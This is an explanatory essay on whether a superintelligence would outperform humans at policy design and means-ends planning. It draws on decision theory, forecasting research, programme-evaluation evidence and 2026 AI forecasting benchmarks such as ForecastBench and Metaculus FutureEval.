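# Would a superintelligence outperform humans at policy design and means-ends planning?

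## What is claimed, and what would count as outperforming humans?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that greatly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, including planning and social skills. Writers have mostly expected such a system to speed up science and technology. Some have also expected it to be good at governing, because it would predict the effects of laws more accurately than any minister or economist and find better ways to achieve whatever aims people set. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated this second expectation in 2003.

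The claim covers both policy design and means-ends planning. A policy is a rule or programme, such as a speed limit, a tax or a vaccination scheme, that an authority adopts to bring about some result among many people. Means-ends planning is the broader activity of choosing and ordering actions to reach an aim that the planner takes as given. Examples include planning a military campaign or a family's move.

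### Bostrom's sentence

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) reserves the word for an intellect that is far better than the most gifted people "in practically every field", from science to wisdom and dealing with others. Deep Blue, the chess computer, does not qualify because it was good at only one thing. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify either. They do things that no individual could, but Bostrom thought them too loosely integrated to count as intellects, and worse than individuals at many tasks, such as holding a conversation.

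Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could surpass human thinkers at ethics, insofar as ethics is a matter of thinking, because it could answer more accurately any ethical question that reasoning and evidence can settle. He extended this claim to "questions of policy and long-term planning", writing that a superintelligence "would outperform humans" at understanding "which policies would lead to which results" and which means would best attain given aims. Bostrom gave no separate argument for the extension. He concluded that people could delegate many investigations and decisions to the system, including working out what they had really meant by a request.

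Read literally, the claim is nearly true by definition, because a superintelligence outperforms the best humans in practically every field, and policy is a field. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", so a system with far more intelligence than any human is by definition a better planner. But "practically every field" allows a few exceptions, and policy might be one of them. The 2012 paper also grants, in a parenthesis, that an agent could be superintelligent without full instrumental rationality in every domain.

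Neil Chilson made a related complaint about two later writers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who define intelligence as predicting the world and steering it. In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (2026), a review for *Reason* magazine, he objected that this definition merges understanding with acting and so builds their conclusion into their premise. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a commute without clearing the traffic. Chilson was criticizing an argument about human extinction, but his complaint also applies to the claim about policy. No definition can show that a system of the defined kind is possible. People can sensibly dispute whether any system could be that much better in this field, by what margin, and whether the margin would matter.

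American readers may now see the word used in a different sense. In September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The government's term therefore covers systems such as spam filters, which are not superintelligences in Bostrom's sense. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

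### The planner's task as a formula

Decision theory has a standard way of writing down what a planner is trying to do. Choose the policy p that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σₛ P(s if the planner carries out p) × U(s)

Here s is a possible outcome, P is the probability of that outcome if the planner carries out the policy, and U, the utility, is a number for how good the outcome is. For each policy, the planner multiplies P by U for every outcome and adds up the products. It then picks the policy with the highest total.

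That line involves four tasks. The first is predicting effects, which means estimating the probabilities. The second is searching for options, because a policy cannot be chosen if nobody has thought of it. The third is valuing outcomes, which means supplying U. The fourth is carrying out p, because the probabilities hold only if the planner actually does so.

Practitioners divide the work in much the same way. *Guidance for decision* is a draft chapter for a handbook of systems analysis, which also has separate chapters on objectives and alternatives, predicting consequences, and implementation. *Evaluating Alternatives*, a set of university lecture notes, lists goals with their weights, the available policies, the relations between policies and goals, and a conclusion about which policy is best. The list leaves out implementation. Bostrom's sentence does too, covering only prediction and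 the choice of means, and it sets valuation aside with the words "given aims".

One mind can be better than another at predicting, searching and executing, but "better at valuing" has no clear meaning until someone has said whose values count. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, bases the distinction between predicting and valuing on a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, any agent that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or behaves as if it had a set of probabilities and a utility function. Anyone can check the probabilities against events, so two excellent predictors with the same information will come to agree. The utility function is a free parameter, so two excellent generals on opposite sides of a war can agree about the terrain and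 want opposite results.

Some writers doubt that the formula is usable where the probabilities have no solid basis. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject it for catastrophic risks from AI. They argue that car insurers can count past accidents and poker players can compute odds, but nobody has a comparable record or model for such risks, and forecasters' guesses differ by orders of magnitude. The AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war, and that deep uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as if it were absent. The reply seems right, since a government that declines to write down probabilities still has to choose, and its choice still depends on what it expects to happen. But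 the formula's answer is no better than the probabilities put into it, and much of the case for superhuman policy design depends on whether a superintelligence could do better than guess at them.

### A city chooses

Suppose a city can afford one of two road-safety measures. Lower speed limits have an 80% chance of preventing 10 deaths a year and otherwise do nothing. Rebuilt junctions have a 50% chance of preventing 20 deaths a year and otherwise do nothing. If U counts deaths prevented, the speed limits are worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 and the junctions are worth 0.5 × 20 = 10, so the city should rebuild the junctions.

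A modest error in prediction can reverse that. The two measures tie if the junctions have a 40% chance of working. If the true chance is 35% rather than 50%, the junctions are worth 7 and the city has picked the worse measure.

A failure of search is easy to miss because the planner never considers the better option. Perhaps the city could rebuild only the worst junctions and use the money saved to lower speed limits on the roads between them, with a 60% chance of preventing 20 deaths a year, or 12 in expectation. A planner who never thinks of this can estimate both original options perfectly and still choose one that prevents two fewer deaths a year in expectation.

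Now suppose the new junctions would destroy a row of homes, and residents consider that loss as bad as three deaths a year. The junctions' value falls to 10 − 3 = 7, below that of the speed limits. Better traffic modelling would not have exposed the planner's mistake, because the planner predicted the traffic correctly but misjudged what residents value.

Execution can fail even when everything else goes right. If the money runs out when half the junctions are built, and those deliver half the benefit, the project is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. New speed-limit signs are harder to leave half finished, though police can fail to enforce the limits. A careful planner would include such risks in the probabilities from the start, which is a reason to treat "the council votes for p" and "the city carries out p" as different events.

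The example also gives a rough idea of how much superhuman prediction could add. An adviser who knew in advance whether each measure would work would recommend the junctions in the half of cases where they work, preventing 20 deaths a year. In the other half, the adviser would recommend the speed limits, which prevent 10 deaths a year when they work. If the two chances are independent, the speed limits work in 80% of those cases, so the average is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 8 = 14 deaths prevented a year, against 10 for a city that knows only the odds. Perfect foresight therefore saves four more lives a year, which is a lot, but it is the most that prediction alone can add with these two options. Any further gain has to come from finding a better option. If the junctions had been expected to prevent 30 deaths a year, and no realistic error could bring that below 8, better prediction would not have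 changed the choice.

Real policy disputes mix these errors. *The Methodology of Normative Policy Analysis* (Robert and Zeckhauser 2011) sorts disputes into two groups. Disputes about how the world works can concern scope (which part of the world the analyst studies), the model (which mechanisms are at work) or the estimates (what numbers go into the model). Economists who argue about the minimum wage often share a scope and a model but differ over the estimates. Disputes about values can concern standing (who counts), criteria (what counts) or weights (how much each counts). In the city example, whether commuters from outside count is a question of standing, and how many lost homes matter as much as three deaths is a question of weights.

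More evidence can settle disputes of fact, but for disputes of value Robert and Zeckhauser recommend compromise. One of their examples is the American fight over health insurance in 2009 and 2010, when the Senate split completely along party lines. They argue that such a split could arise only if ideology, values and party loyalty drove much of the disagreement, and differing estimates much less. If they are right, a planner with perfect estimates would have left much of that disagreement unresolved.

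### Which humans?

"Outperform humans" could mean at least three things, and they differ a great deal in difficulty.

The easiest standard to meet is outperforming a single expert, such as a transport economist or an experienced general. Bostrom uses this standard when he defines superintelligence by comparison with the best human brains, so a superintelligence would meet it almost by definition.

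Outperforming the best institutions is a harder test than outperforming the best individuals. A finance ministry has hundreds of specialists, private data and decades of records of its own mistakes. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence would "possibly" be better than all humans taken together at scientific research, and his definition doesn't guarantee even that much for policy. Some institutions already beat every individual at something. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the stock market, where today's prices predict tomorrow's better than any one person can across a very wide range of companies, although an investor such as Warren Buffett may do better on a particular share. A system could therefore be wiser than every living economist and still be little better than the market at predicting prices.

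The remaining comparison is with people who use AI tools. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is the only one worth making. They see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI, since tool use is a large part of human intelligence. They concede that chess is different, because the human in a human-machine team can hardly do better there than defer to the machine. People with access to a superintelligence can always copy its answer, so it can outperform them only where they wrongly overrule it or take too long to check its answer.

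The AI Futures Project objects that the supposed upper limit of human forecasting keeps rising. The group suggests that a writer in 1980 would have set it at professional pundits, a writer in 2010 at the single superforecaster (a person whose record in forecasting tournaments puts them among the most accurate), and a writer in 2020 at a team of superforecasters without software. This is a good reason not to treat the best current human performance as a fixed limit. Which comparison to use depends on the decision at hand. A mayor wondering whether to ask an AI system for advice needs to know only that it is better than the mayor's current advisers. Bostrom's proposal went further, with people handing over decisions as well as investigations. Performance would justify that only if the system did at least as well alone as it does with people checking and correcting it.

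### Keeping score

Prediction is the easiest of the four tasks to grade, usually with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Suppose an adviser gives an 80% chance that the new speed limits will prevent ten deaths. The adviser scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if they do and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if they do not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

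Squaring the gap makes honesty the best strategy. An adviser who believes 80% and reports 80% can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Reporting 100% to sound decisive raises the expected score to 0.20, which is worse. Glenn Brier of the United States Weather Bureau proposed the method in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) because he wanted a way of checking forecasts that would not tempt forecasters to say something other than what they thought.

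Brier illustrated his score with ten rain forecasts. Rain fell on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another could do no better than to say 30% each time. That constant forecast, a base rate, scores 0.42 on Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2. The actual forecasts scored 0.19. On the modern scale, which runs from 0 to 1, the figures are 0.21 and 0.095. Comparing a score with the base rate's is more informative than looking at the score alone, which depends on both the forecaster's skill and the difficulty of the questions.

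For policy, the method can score only the forecast for the option that is chosen. If the city lowers its speed limits instead of rebuilding its junctions, it never observes what the rebuilt junctions would have done, so it can't score that forecast.

Scores also show how a system could outperform humans and still not do well. If a hundred events each have a true chance of 30%, and nothing observable in advance distinguishes them, the best score any forecaster can expect is 0.21. Given enough questions, a superintelligence that scores 0.21 would beat leading human experts who score 0.22, but a government that switched to it would hardly notice the difference. If there were clues to find, as there were in the weather behind Brier's ten forecasts, the same superintelligence might halve the experts' score.

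Narayanan and Kapoor believe that the irreducible error in forecasting political events such as elections is high, that trained people are already close to the limit, and that AI will not meaningfully outperform them, especially when they work in teams with simple software. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says that events have falsified, or soon will falsify, their predictions about forecasting and persuasion. The AI Futures Project accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason why human ability should be at the limit. It still grants that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well, and that the room left for improvement in forecasting "may not be very much".

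## Why expect greater intelligence to make a better planner?

Other writers have offered support for the argument that Bostrom left out. Psychologists and programme evaluators have recorded how often human forecasts and plans fail, which suggests there is room for a better planner. Computers have physical advantages over brains. Decision theorists have proved that free information never makes an agent expect to do worse. These considerations are independent and support the claim to very different degrees.

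### How much room do human planners leave?

Herbert Simon argued in *Administrative Behavior* (1947), a study of how people in organizations decide, that real administrators have too little time, knowledge and computing power to know every option and always pick the best, as economists used to imagine. He called this condition bounded rationality. He called what administrators do instead "satisficing", which means going through the options until they find one that is good enough. For example, a city is satisficing if it compares two road-safety measures and never thinks of combining them.

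The psychologist Philip Tetlock measured part of the gap between real and ideal judgement. Between 1984 and 2003 he collected about 28,000 predictions about politics and economics from 284 officials, professors, journalists and other experts, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to his summary in the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, the experts were often only slightly more accurate than chance and usually less accurate than simple extrapolation formulas. Experts with the biggest media profiles tended to be less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues. "Hedgehogs", who see everything through one theory, did worse than more eclectic "foxes", especially on long-term forecasts within their own specialty.

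Those results probably understate what experts can do. The economist Bryan Caplan, in Econlib (2005), complained of severe selection in Tetlock's sample, and leaving out the questions experts find easy would make any profession look bad. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues added in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that the study promised its experts anonymity and had no public winners and losers, so they had little incentive to do their best work. Tetlock's study also graded forecasts of events, such as whether a state would hold together, rather than of what a policy would do.

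People's forecasts improved when they had a reason to try. In 2011 an American intelligence research agency started a forecasting tournament, which a team led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won. Tetlock and colleagues found that training forecasters to avoid common biases gave an advantage of about 10%, and that working in teams or prediction markets gave roughly another 10%. They put the top 2% of forecasters into separate teams, which in the second year beat the accuracy target the agency had set for the fourth year.

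The largest gain, about 35% over a plain average, came from a formula for combining forecasts. The formula moves the crowd's average further from 50%, because each forecaster lacks some of the evidence that others have and so makes a more cautious forecast. If the average is 70%, or odds of 7 to 3, squaring the odds gives 49 to 9, or about 84%. So it was possible to forecast much better than the experts in Tetlock's first study, and people have since made some of that improvement with the help of statistics.

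The record of social programmes bears more directly on policy. After reading many evaluations, the sociologist Peter Rossi summed up his impression in two mock laws. In *The Iron Law of Evaluation and Other Metallic Rules*, Rossi (1987) held that the expected measured effect of any large social programme is zero, and that the better the evaluation, the more likely it is to find no effect. In *The “Iron Law of Evaluation” Reconsidered*, Rossi (2003) admitted that he had done no empirical research for the laws and said that nobody should take them seriously as stated, but he still believed that most evaluations find little or no effect.

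Randomized trials, which assign people at random to a programme or a comparison group, support his view. The website Straight Talk on Evidence reports that about 90% of 90 education interventions tested in such trials had weak or no positive effects, as did about 75% of employment programmes. In Vital City's *When ‘Can’t Miss’ Programs Fail*, Jeffrey Liebman cites a review of ten trials of large federal programmes. Nine found weak or no effects, and one found a modest benefit.

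A high failure rate supports the case for superhuman planning only if better planning would have prevented the failures. Rossi mostly blamed the designers, who he thought misunderstood the problem, chose an unsuitable remedy or carried it out badly, with little help from a social science that was still immature. A better planner might avoid such mistakes. But in *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World* (2023), Megan Stevenson, an economist who studies criminal justice, reviewed more than fifty years of trials of interventions such as job training, therapy, boot camps and housing vouchers, and found that most had little lasting effect. She thinks this is because stabilizing forces push people back towards the path they were already on, small interventions rarely set off large changes, and what works in one town often fails in the next. If she is right, a more intelligent designer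 could not have found better versions of many of these programmes.

Liebman's examples tend to support her view. He points to failures among the most admired programmes, such as a scheme in Camden to manage the care of very frequent hospital patients. Its organizers paid plenty of attention to implementation.

Even on Stevenson's view, a planner could gain a lot by choosing better. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate programmes work and nobody can improve any of them. A government that funds ten at random gets one that works, on average, while a planner who could tell which ones work would get ten. The real gain would be smaller because some apparent successes are luck. A conventional significance test will pass two or three of 100 useless programmes as beneficial. Stevenson also limits her claim to the narrow interventions that suit randomized trials. Governments can't pilot a systemic reform before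 adopting it, so the trials are little evidence of how much better a superintelligence could do there.

### What computers have that brains lack

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, argues in *The Problem* (2024) that computers have physical advantages over brains. MIRI says transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and computers can have far larger working memories. Engineers can sometimes make an AI system ten times bigger by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain. MIRI's favourite precedent is the board game Go. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match against a professional to never losing one, and a later system, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed every human player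 after three days of training, without seeing any human games.

The clearest benefit for a planner is in search. A bill with 20 optional clauses has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible versions. A committee that spent one minute on each would need two years of continuous work, while a computer that scored a million versions a second would finish in about a second. Faster search extends Simon's limit but doesn't remove it, since a bill with 60 optional clauses has more than 10¹⁸ versions, which would take the same computer about 36,500 years to score. A superintelligence would therefore have to satisfice too, though with a much higher standard for "good enough".

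Fast scoring helps only if the scores are accurate. A Go program can play a game to the end to determine the winner, but nobody has a comparable simulator for a housing bill. Searching more options with a poor model also makes a planner more overconfident. If all versions of the bill are equally good and the planner's estimates err at random, with a standard deviation of one point, the best-looking of ten versions will on average seem about 1.5 points better than it is, and the best-looking of a million almost 5 points better. A planner that understands this can lower its estimate for the top-scoring version, but that won't reveal which version is best.

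Copying has a similar limit. A government could put a copy of one excellent planner in every district, which it can't do with an excellent civil servant, but the copies add less when they all work on the same forecast. Averaging a crowd's forecasts works because people's errors partly cancel, but copies share most of their errors. If half the variance of each copy's error is common to all of them, averaging the forecasts of a million copies doesn't reduce that half.

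Narayanan and Kapoor think speed matters in few real-world tasks. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they think people can build narrow tools for the fast part and stay in charge of the rest. They contrast AlphaZero, which taught itself board games in hours, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades because safety limited how quickly developers could expand learning on real roads. Policy seems closer to driving than to board games, with slower feedback. The hardware argument therefore gives good reason to expect better search but much less reason to expect better prediction.

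### Doing whatever humans do, and more

Another argument is that a system that can do whatever human planners do, and more, can always fall back on the human plan, so it should do at least as well. This argument does not depend on how badly humans plan or how fast computers run. Adding options to a list cannot make its best option worse. For information, the statistician I. J. Good published a theorem in 1967 showing that free information never lowers a decision maker's expected utility, as judged by the decision maker.

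Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why, if a probability is only a relation between a statement and some evidence, someone betting on a horse should prefer the probability based on more of the evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of Good's answer in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

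The city's choice shows how the theorem works. Rebuilding the junctions has a 50% chance of preventing 20 deaths a year, and lowering speed limits prevents 8 in expectation. Suppose the city can first get a free study that predicts whether rebuilding will work and is right 80% of the time, whether it will or not. Half the time the study predicts success, which raises the chance that rebuilding works to 80%. The city then rebuilds and prevents 16 deaths a year in expectation. The other half of the time the study predicts failure, so rebuilding would prevent only 4, and the city lowers speed limits to prevent 8. On average, the city prevents 12 deaths a year with the study and 10 without it.

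For the proof, multiply each of these values by the 50% chance of the prediction that goes with it:

| | Study predicts success | Study predicts failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild junctions | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Lower speed limits | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Best choice in each column | 8 | 4 | 12 |

Without the study, the city has to pick one row, and the better row totals 10. With the study, it can pick the larger number in each column, for a total of 12. Picking column by column can never give less, because the city remains free to pick the same row every time. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the general proof, which comes down to one inequality:

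Σₖ maxⱼ f(j,k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j,k)

Here f(j,k) is the number in the table for act j and result k. The two sides are equal when some act is best whatever the result. A study that was right only 55% of the time would be worthless to the city, because even after a prediction of failure, rebuilding would be worth 0.45 × 20 = 9, which is more than 8.

Skyrms also shows that the theorem holds when an agent thinks harder without making new observations, provided it trusts its future judgment. This means that its current probability for a statement, given that it will later assign the statement 70%, is 70%. The result is therefore relevant to intelligence as well as to data.

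The theorem has conditions that planners often fail to meet. Getting the information must take no money, time or other resources. If waiting for the study would lead to more than two deaths, the city should act at once, so a fast machine has an edge over a slow committee here. Gathering the information must also not disturb what is being studied, as happens in Skyrms's example of a film comedian who lights a match to make sure it is dry. The agent must update its beliefs soundly and then choose well, unlike Skyrms's "compulsive loser", who learns correctly but picks the worst act anyway. Finally, no one else must react to what the agent learns. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists results going back to 1971 in which other people's reactions make information harmful.

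The agent must also be free to ignore what it learns. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves this for agents who work with a range of probabilities and judge each option by its worst case. The city example shows it for ordinary expected utility. If a law forced the city to follow the study that is right 55% of the time, the city could expect 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 8 = 9.5, which is less than the 10 it gets by always rebuilding. Officials who must follow an AI system's recommendation could likewise do worse than they would without it.

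The theorem's main limitation is that it guarantees a gain only "by the decision maker's own lights". If the city believes the study is 80% accurate but it is really no better than a coin toss, the city still expects to prevent 12 deaths but prevents only 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9 on average. Good compared a single agent before and after it learned something, so to conclude that a superintelligence would do better than a finance ministry, we also have to assume that it shares the ministry's aims, knows what the ministry knows and judges the reliability of evidence at least as well.

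Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of what organizations know is tacit and has never been written down. For example, a veteran official may know which mayors will quietly ignore a new rule. An AI system that hasn't been told this cannot do everything the official does, however intelligent it is.

### Can a system think its way to better predictions?

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, presses the point about data further. Sebastian Benthall's target was Bostrom's scenario of an intelligence explosion, in which a system keeps rewriting itself to become more intelligent. Getting more intelligent in a field partly means predicting it better, Benthall reasoned, so he asked how far a system could improve its predictions by changing only itself. He modelled prediction with Bayes's rule:

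P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing data D. P(H) is the prior, the probability of H before seeing the data, and P(D|H) is the probability of seeing those data if H is true.

Benthall identified four factors that determine how good a system's predictions are: the accuracy of its computation, its speed, its prior and its data. Accuracy can't get better than applying Bayes' rule perfectly, and hardware limits speed. A system can't improve its prior by reasoning, because the prior is by definition what it believes before it learns from the data. The data have no upper limit, but a system has to interact with the world to get more. Benthall concluded that an intelligence explosion through self-modification alone is very unlikely, though he granted that his argument was not decisive.

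A deployed superintelligence could learn about the world by reading government statistics, asking questions and watching what happens after a law changes. The AI Futures Project notes that ChatGPT already has a few hundred million conversations a day, and asks how efficient a system would have to be to learn something useful about society from them. The group also argues that self-driving cars have progressed slowly because present systems use data inefficiently, since teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It sees no reason why that inefficiency should last.

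This reply answers much of the objection. Perfect computation is an upper limit, but human planners are nowhere near it, so a system could surpass them long before reaching it. The prior is also fixed only within a single calculation. Over time, earlier conclusions become part of the prior for later problems, and a system that has learned from most of the written record starts a new problem with a prior that no single person has.

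The point about data is partly right. Stevenson imagines a trial of a drug treatment programme with 100 people in the programme and 100 outside it. If about 24% of each group would fail a drug test anyway, the difference between the groups will vary by about 6 percentage points through chance alone. A real reduction of 5 points could easily go unnoticed, and no amount of intelligence can extract a clear answer from those 200 results. Halving that variation takes four times as many people. Some data also takes years to collect. Finding out whether a nursery programme raised adult earnings takes about twenty years.

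Narayanan and Kapoor add that learning about economic policy will probably require experiments on people, and that societies probably won't and shouldn't let AI developers scale those up quickly. A superintelligence could learn more from existing data and design better experiments, but it would still have to wait years to see how a policy for children affects them as adults. This is a reason to expect a smaller lead for the machine wherever the evidence is thin, but not to expect human ministries to stay ahead, since they face the same limits.

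### Is there a single scale of intelligence?

All of these arguments depend on "more intelligent" having a definite meaning. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it does, arguing that intelligence is poorly defined, especially as a comparison between species, and can't be measured along one dimension. They prefer to talk about power, the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. In that sense, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology, and AI is one more tool that adds to human power. This is why they insist on comparing AI with people who use AI.

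The AI Futures Project answers the objection that intelligence has no single dimension with a 2017 parody paper that claims to prove no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size has no single dimension either. A snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is longer than a person but much thinner, and one could ask whether a person standing on a train is larger than the train. People can still say that a jumbo jet is larger than a human. In the same way, the group argues, it may be pointless to ask whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew.

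The parody refutes the claim that superintelligence is incoherent. A system that beat the best humans at predicting, searching and carrying out plans would be the better planner however one weighted those skills. The parody doesn't help with the mixed cases that are likely to come first, such as a system that is far better at searching for options but slightly worse at guessing how voters will react. The distinction between intelligence and power doesn't undermine Bostrom's sentence, which is only about understanding. Like Chilson's complaint, it counts against anyone who infers "will get its way" from "understands best" without further argument.

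An official can always copy an AI adviser's answer, so Good's theorem favours Narayanan and Kapoor on the comparison with aided humans, provided the official updates soundly. Wrongly overruling the adviser can lose much of the benefit. Suppose the city's free study comes from an AI system, and an official overrules it one time in four for reasons unconnected with whether the junctions will work. Each time, the official picks the worse option, which is worth 6 on average, so the expected result falls from 12 to 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 6 = 10.5. That removes three-quarters of the benefit of having the adviser. An official who overrules the system only on learning something it doesn't know, such as that the builder is about to go bankrupt, can do better than 12. These two situations get harder to tell apart as the adviser improves, because more of its apparent mistakes will be correct answers that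 the official doesn't understand.

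## How well does AI forecast events today?

At the end of 2026, the best AI systems forecast events a few weeks or months ahead about as accurately as the best human forecasters. In mid-2025, professionals still beat the best bots by a wide margin. Most of the evidence comes from two organizations, the Forecasting Research Institute and the forecasting platform Metaculus. Nearly all of it concerns event forecasts, which give the probability that something will happen without assuming that anyone takes a particular action to change it.

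### Level with the superforecasters of 2024

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, a test in which people and AI systems forecast future events. Half the questions in each round are dataset questions, which a program generates from public records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. The other half are market questions, taken from sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where crowds bet on events or estimate their chances. Language models are well suited to dataset questions, which involve looking up many figures and working out base rates. The institute regards market questions as the better test of judgement because they more often concern one-off events.

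In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system came from the company Cassi AI, and the others from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, gets forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. On market questions, it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, the first time an AI system had done so. On dataset questions, AI had already reached parity with superforecasters in May.

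"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The institute calculated a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, the system would still fall at least this far behind by chance 41% of the time. The p-value for Google DeepMind's system was 0.14, which a slightly less accurate forecaster could easily produce. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with a win for AI.

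The economist Tim Harford explains the scores in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). Perfect foresight scores 100, and answering 50% to every question scores 50. Superforecasters score 68.9 and the best AI systems 68.8, so both are closer to the score for guessing than to a perfect score. Ordinary people score 62.8, and language models with no special tuning score a little over 61. A forecaster could earn 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and a 31.1% chance to every event that didn't.

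According to Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, the 39 superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts only once, on 21 July 2024. AI systems have been answering different questions since then, so the institute adjusts for difficulty. For a market question, it subtracts the squared error of the market price from the forecaster's squared error. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that now have answers, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, which gives the superforecasters an adjusted score of −0.0173. Cassi's adjusted score is slightly better, at −0.0220.

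The institute warns that this extrapolation gets less reliable with time. It promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but seems to have published no results from it by early December.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, responded later in July with *Not So Fast*. The company objected that AI systems, which keep improving, were being compared with how people performed two years ago. It added that those people worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss their forecasts with one another and keep revising them.

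ForecastBench uses the median of the superforecasters' answers, and combining forecasts brings some of the benefit of a team, so the complaint that they worked alone is weaker than it looks. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* even thought the comparison was unfair to the AI, since it set a single model against a crowd. That was a fair point about the single models of 2025, but Cassi's system combines several models.

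Good Judgment also criticizes the questions. Its examples of supposed market questions are whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports databases and climate records provide much of the information needed to answer both. The company's own clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, where data are sparse.

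Some superforecasters share these doubts. One quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* pointed out that the institute tests several AI systems every two weeks, so one will eventually pass the human mark by luck. This is a good reason not to read much into any single system's rank, but it matters less for the July result, in which systems from three companies were all close to the mark.

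### Do the systems copy the market?

Good Judgment's most serious criticism is that AI systems may be copying market prices rather than forecasting. For each question taken from a prediction market, ForecastBench shows all participants the market's price from ten days before forecasts are due. Forecasts by GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

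Dominus compared 423,396 forecasts with market prices. Of the 527 entries that made them, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price. Among that many entries, a few will seem to beat the market by luck, and after correcting for this, Dominus found none that demonstrably did. The test is somewhat harsh because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which is more accurate than the older price that forecasters saw. But even against the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying it.

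The institute's own basic models, which lack the tools that competitors use, did much better on market questions when they were shown the market price. They scored 51.5 without it, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price they saw would have earned 70.9, so their own reasoning made the forecasts worse.

Copying market prices can't explain Cassi's result, however. Its system scored 76.6 on market questions in August, and the superforecasters scored 75.6. Even copying the newer price, which no forecaster was given, would have scored only 72.3. Dominus tests these two entries separately from the rest, because others had singled them out before the analysis began, and finds that each probably added something to the market's estimate. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right.

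Good Judgment cites another test, in which the *Financial Times* compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on American interest-rate decisions since November 2024. By Good Judgment's account, the superforecasters did better than the AI system, which only matched the market and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the rate cut of September 2025, the superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, when the market was in the low 90s and the AI system had been below 90%. All three got the question right, and their Brier scores differed by only about 0.01, which is little evidence of better judgement. A forecaster who gives 100% forecasts will also eventually be wrong and receive a large Brier penalty.

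Reliance on betting-market prices would be a weakness for a planner even if the forecasts were accurate. Bettors offer odds on elections and interest rates, but a city choosing between new junctions and lower speed limits will rarely find a market on either option.

### Bots against professionals on the same questions

Metaculus runs a more direct contest, called FutureEval, in which bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions. Metaculus chose the professionals for their records on its site. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that in early 2026, bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and ten professionals answered 99 of them. The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had the last hour and a half of that time and could not see the professionals'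 forecasts or discussion.

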